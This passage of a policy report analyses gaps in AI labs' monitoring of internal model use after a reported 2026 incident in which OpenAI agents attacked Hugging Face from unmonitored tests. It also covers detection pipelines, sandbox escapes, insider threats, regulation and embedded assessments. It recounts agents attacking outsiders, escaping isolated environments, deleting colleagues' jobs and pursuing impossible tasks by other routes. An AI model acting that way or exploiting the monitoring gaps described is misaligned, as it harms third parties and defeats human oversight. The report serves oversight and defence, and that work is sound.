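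OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. The models also stop if the system fails, so an agent would gain little by crashing it. But in July most of the delay came before anyone began stopping the tests, and a faster shutdown doesn't help when staff decide that a test can continue, as they did on 27 June.

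Detection in stages is cheaper than having the best investigator read everything, but anything the first stage misses never reaches the later ones. If the first-stage detectors catch 90% of serious misconduct and the investigators recognise 90% of what reaches them, the system catches 81%. A company can estimate the detectors' catch rate by having the investigators read a random sample of the activity that the detectors did not flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of internal traffic, simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents among its checks.

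AI models may also misunderstand the reasoning they read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, found that AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong" or hard to understand. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt chain-of-thought monitoring. The criticism is fair, but reconstructing what 700 agents did over several days is harder than noticing that one of them is discussing a break-in. A monitor that writes poor explanations could still page someone at the right time, though that person would then have 30 minutes to work out what was happening, perhaps with a misleading summary.

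OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A research team that spends $1 million running a model would need another $200,000 to monitor it, which gives the team a reason to ask for an exemption. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the coverage from the 20% figure.

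The Sol threshold also exempts weaker models from monitoring. This may be a sensible way to save money, but it depends on OpenAI correctly judging what each model can do, which it failed to do in July. Even a weaker model can do a lot of damage with an administrator's login. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor every model connected to tools, which would remove the threshold.

OpenAI has also changed the test environments, and says that technical controls now bar high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes offline environments and a large exercise in which the company's models tried to break out of them. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. They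 are a reason to monitor an environment just as closely when it is supposed to be sealed.

These measures cover internal models and test runs well. But they mainly defend against misbehaving models, and only partly against staff. A monitor that looks for data theft might detect an employee using an agent to steal data, but not an employee who steals it by hand.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

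Anthropic's main new safeguard for its tests acts sooner than OpenAI's. When its classifier detects a model trying to escape the test environment or finding an unintended internet connection, it blocks the action before it runs, without waiting for staff to decide, then ends the task and alerts a person. However, it covers a narrower range of misconduct. An agent with permission to use the internet could still attack a stranger without trying to escape, as happened at AISI.

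Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its best models as agents, which leaves some use unmonitored. The company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls should help with cases like the unmonitored agent that deleted other people's jobs, but they may do little against an employee who weakens the safeguards on purpose.

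Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data, which is a more useful measure against insiders. If 50 accounts have such access instead of 500, the company can monitor each one ten times as closely with the same effort. Most of this work began in April, before the incidents, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy to help with it.

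Anthropic's rules also reach outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It has asked them to commit to several practices:

- Keep the test offline by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task can be solved, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to succeed.
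- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what it can't do.

The last of these came from Anthropic's mistake of telling its models that they had no internet access. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if someone leaves the connection open. In August, Anthropic was still writing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, although some of these partners may face the same risks.

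Google DeepMind had addressed part of the problem earlier. Its September 2025 revision of the Frontier Safety Framework extended safety reviews beyond public releases to also cover large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. These reviews don't necessarily cover small tests, and the Hugging Face attack began in tests.

### Security levels and insiders

Before AI agents became a serious threat to their own developers, most proposals dealt with the theft of model weights. In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, which defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

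| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Those powers' highest-priority operations |

RAND's security levels cover insiders only from level 3, so a company at level 2 shouldn't expect to stop its own staff from stealing model weights. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running an insider-threat programme. It expected level 5 to require years of further investment, and the SL5 Task Force has since worked on what that level would involve.

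RAND's levels are useful for comparing companies, but they measure only protection against the theft of model weights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without stealing any weights. The isolation that protects weights would probably also have made it harder for the agents to reach the internet, but a company could protect its weights well and still leave its tests unmonitored.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more dangerous models, with Claude Opus 4. Shortly before, it had changed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", roughly people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the model weights. Greenblatt objected that this group might include a large share of the company's employees.

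The exclusion in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left out the people best placed to steal the weights. Cappelli and colleagues had recommended the opposite 20 years earlier. The exclusion limited what Anthropic promised to withstand, not how closely it watched anyone, so it was not itself a monitoring exemption. Admitting that a defence won't stop a determined insider is also arguably better than claiming that it will. But the ASL-3 label was not evidence that Anthropic could stop a well-placed employee.

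### Proposals on internal use

Companies often use their best models internally long before the public hears of them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. In the guide, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they ask developers to write a risk report each time they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to explain in the report why it is safe.

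The guide treats insider threats as one of two main routes to harm, so it covers trusted staff explicitly. It suggests that developers share most details about insiders with regulators in confidence. This keeps the details from thieves, but the public has to trust the regulator to notice a weak answer.

A report prompted by a new model can also miss exemptions granted later. For example, a company might report on a model in March and stop monitoring one team's use of it in May. Because the model hasn't changed, the company may see no need for another report. It would help if a new exemption also counted as a reason to update the report.

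Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine models much earlier. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

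Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more concerned about the people in charge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, because the AI could do work that now requires many people's cooperation. They recommend that safeguards against such use also bind a company's own leaders.

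This scenario is much more speculative than the theft of weights. But sending alerts about executives to the board would help against both this scenario and ordinary misconduct like Peter Williams's. It would be harder to protect the engineers who run the monitor from an order to switch it off.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have adopted rules on internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues say all three require developers to plan for its risks, carry out the plan and report on the remaining risk.

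| Rules | Internal use | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies that sign it assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life | Background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights; protection against a model copying itself out |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish a plan and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments | The plan covers theft of unreleased weights by people inside or outside the company |
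| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Planning and reporting duties similar to California's | Similar to California's |

The EU code is the most specific about insiders, and it sensibly treats a model that tries to escape as an insider threat. Its background checks have the usual limits of vetting. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act by other means.

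California's law requires a developer's plan to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This protection could matter more than the plan, because some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the attack.

However, these laws largely let developers choose their own safeguards. A company could publish an accurate plan for monitoring staff use that leaves out its tests, unless a regulator insisted that tests count as internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to show how the company meets the Californian and European rules, says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. The word "may" allows assessment during development but doesn't commit the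 company to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from tests that nobody was monitoring.

The reporting rules leave another gap because they cover only catastrophic risk. A company may not have to tell anyone when an agent deletes colleagues' work or a contractor uses the wrong model, since these incidents are unlikely to meet that standard. Such small failures are often the best evidence that an exemption exists. The state might receive thousands of reports if companies had to submit them all, so there is a reasonable case against requiring that, but a regulator could ask for a count by team and environment.

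Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for the most advanced models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Outside inspection

Anyone relying on a company's own report has to trust that the company knows about its exemptions. Anthropic published a risk report without realising that its contractors' classifiers were off. An outsider who could look at the systems might have noticed.

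In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three subjects: how a company monitors its agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the company's models are aligned. The first two would cover most of the monitoring exemptions relevant to this report.

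OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team will cover training, evaluations and internal use, and will check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

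Apollo's team will have about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 combined for the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Semafor reports that those three found about 1,300 transcripts.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments and approves of the four organisations, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September. Apollo says its staff will have "scoped rules of access", which supports his argument. An assessor who can see only agreed systems may never find a monitoring exemption that the company has forgotten.

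#### Independence

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR's report on the attack, objected that no other industry would call it independent, because OpenAI could remove material and could refuse future access if it disliked the findings. METR partly addressed this in the report, stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the exceptions it points out.

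That is reassuring about redactions but not about future access. An assessor who hopes to return has a reason to be polite, even if the company never threatens anyone. METR had also admitted to leaving some unflattering claims out of an earlier report. This doesn't make the findings worthless, since METR published a detailed account of a serious failure, including facts that embarrassed OpenAI.

Apollo has negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to show it a system, Apollo can say so, and readers can then judge how much weight to give a favourable finding. Granting this right doesn't reveal the company's secrets, so there seems to be no good reason to refuse it to any assessor. A company could still end the arrangement, but doing so would at least attract attention.

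Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or disprove specific claims a company makes about safety. OpenAI's 99.9% figure for its coding agents would have been a good claim to test. An assessor could list every agent that used the company's computers in a week, then check how many had a monitoring record. The ExploitGym tests would have appeared on the list but not in the monitoring records.

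#### Confidentiality and trust

Inspection gives more people access to secrets, which is the usual objection to it. If a company has 1,000 trusted employees and admits 20 assessors who are equally likely to steal something, the risk of theft rises by about 2%, which seems worth accepting to find a serious gap. The risk would be larger if the assessors could see more than most employees, or if a foreign intelligence service found them easier to recruit. GovAI thinks that working inside the company can be safer than other access because the company's own security controls apply, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises.

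Assessors also become trusted insiders, so the company should monitor them as it monitors its staff. But a company that sees everything an assessor does can learn which problem the assessor is investigating and prepare an answer. Exempting assessors from monitoring would protect their independence, but it would also create unmonitored accounts that a thief would like to use. A better solution is to record everything assessors do and let someone outside the teams under review read the records, perhaps a board committee. OpenAI already has a board committee that oversees safety and security.

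#### Cost and timing

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. A company can't investigate every small incident this way, but if it needed 20 such investigations a year, that would suggest a bigger problem than their cost.

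Many of the people calling for assessments would also carry them out. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is now one of OpenAI's assessors and offers a monitoring product, but its argument about the research model is still sound.

The present agreements are also temporary. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous assessment is especially important for exemptions because a company can create one in a minute. If OpenAI excluded a new test environment from monitoring the day after Transluce's six weeks ended, an accurate report from Transluce could still mislead readers about what OpenAI was monitoring.
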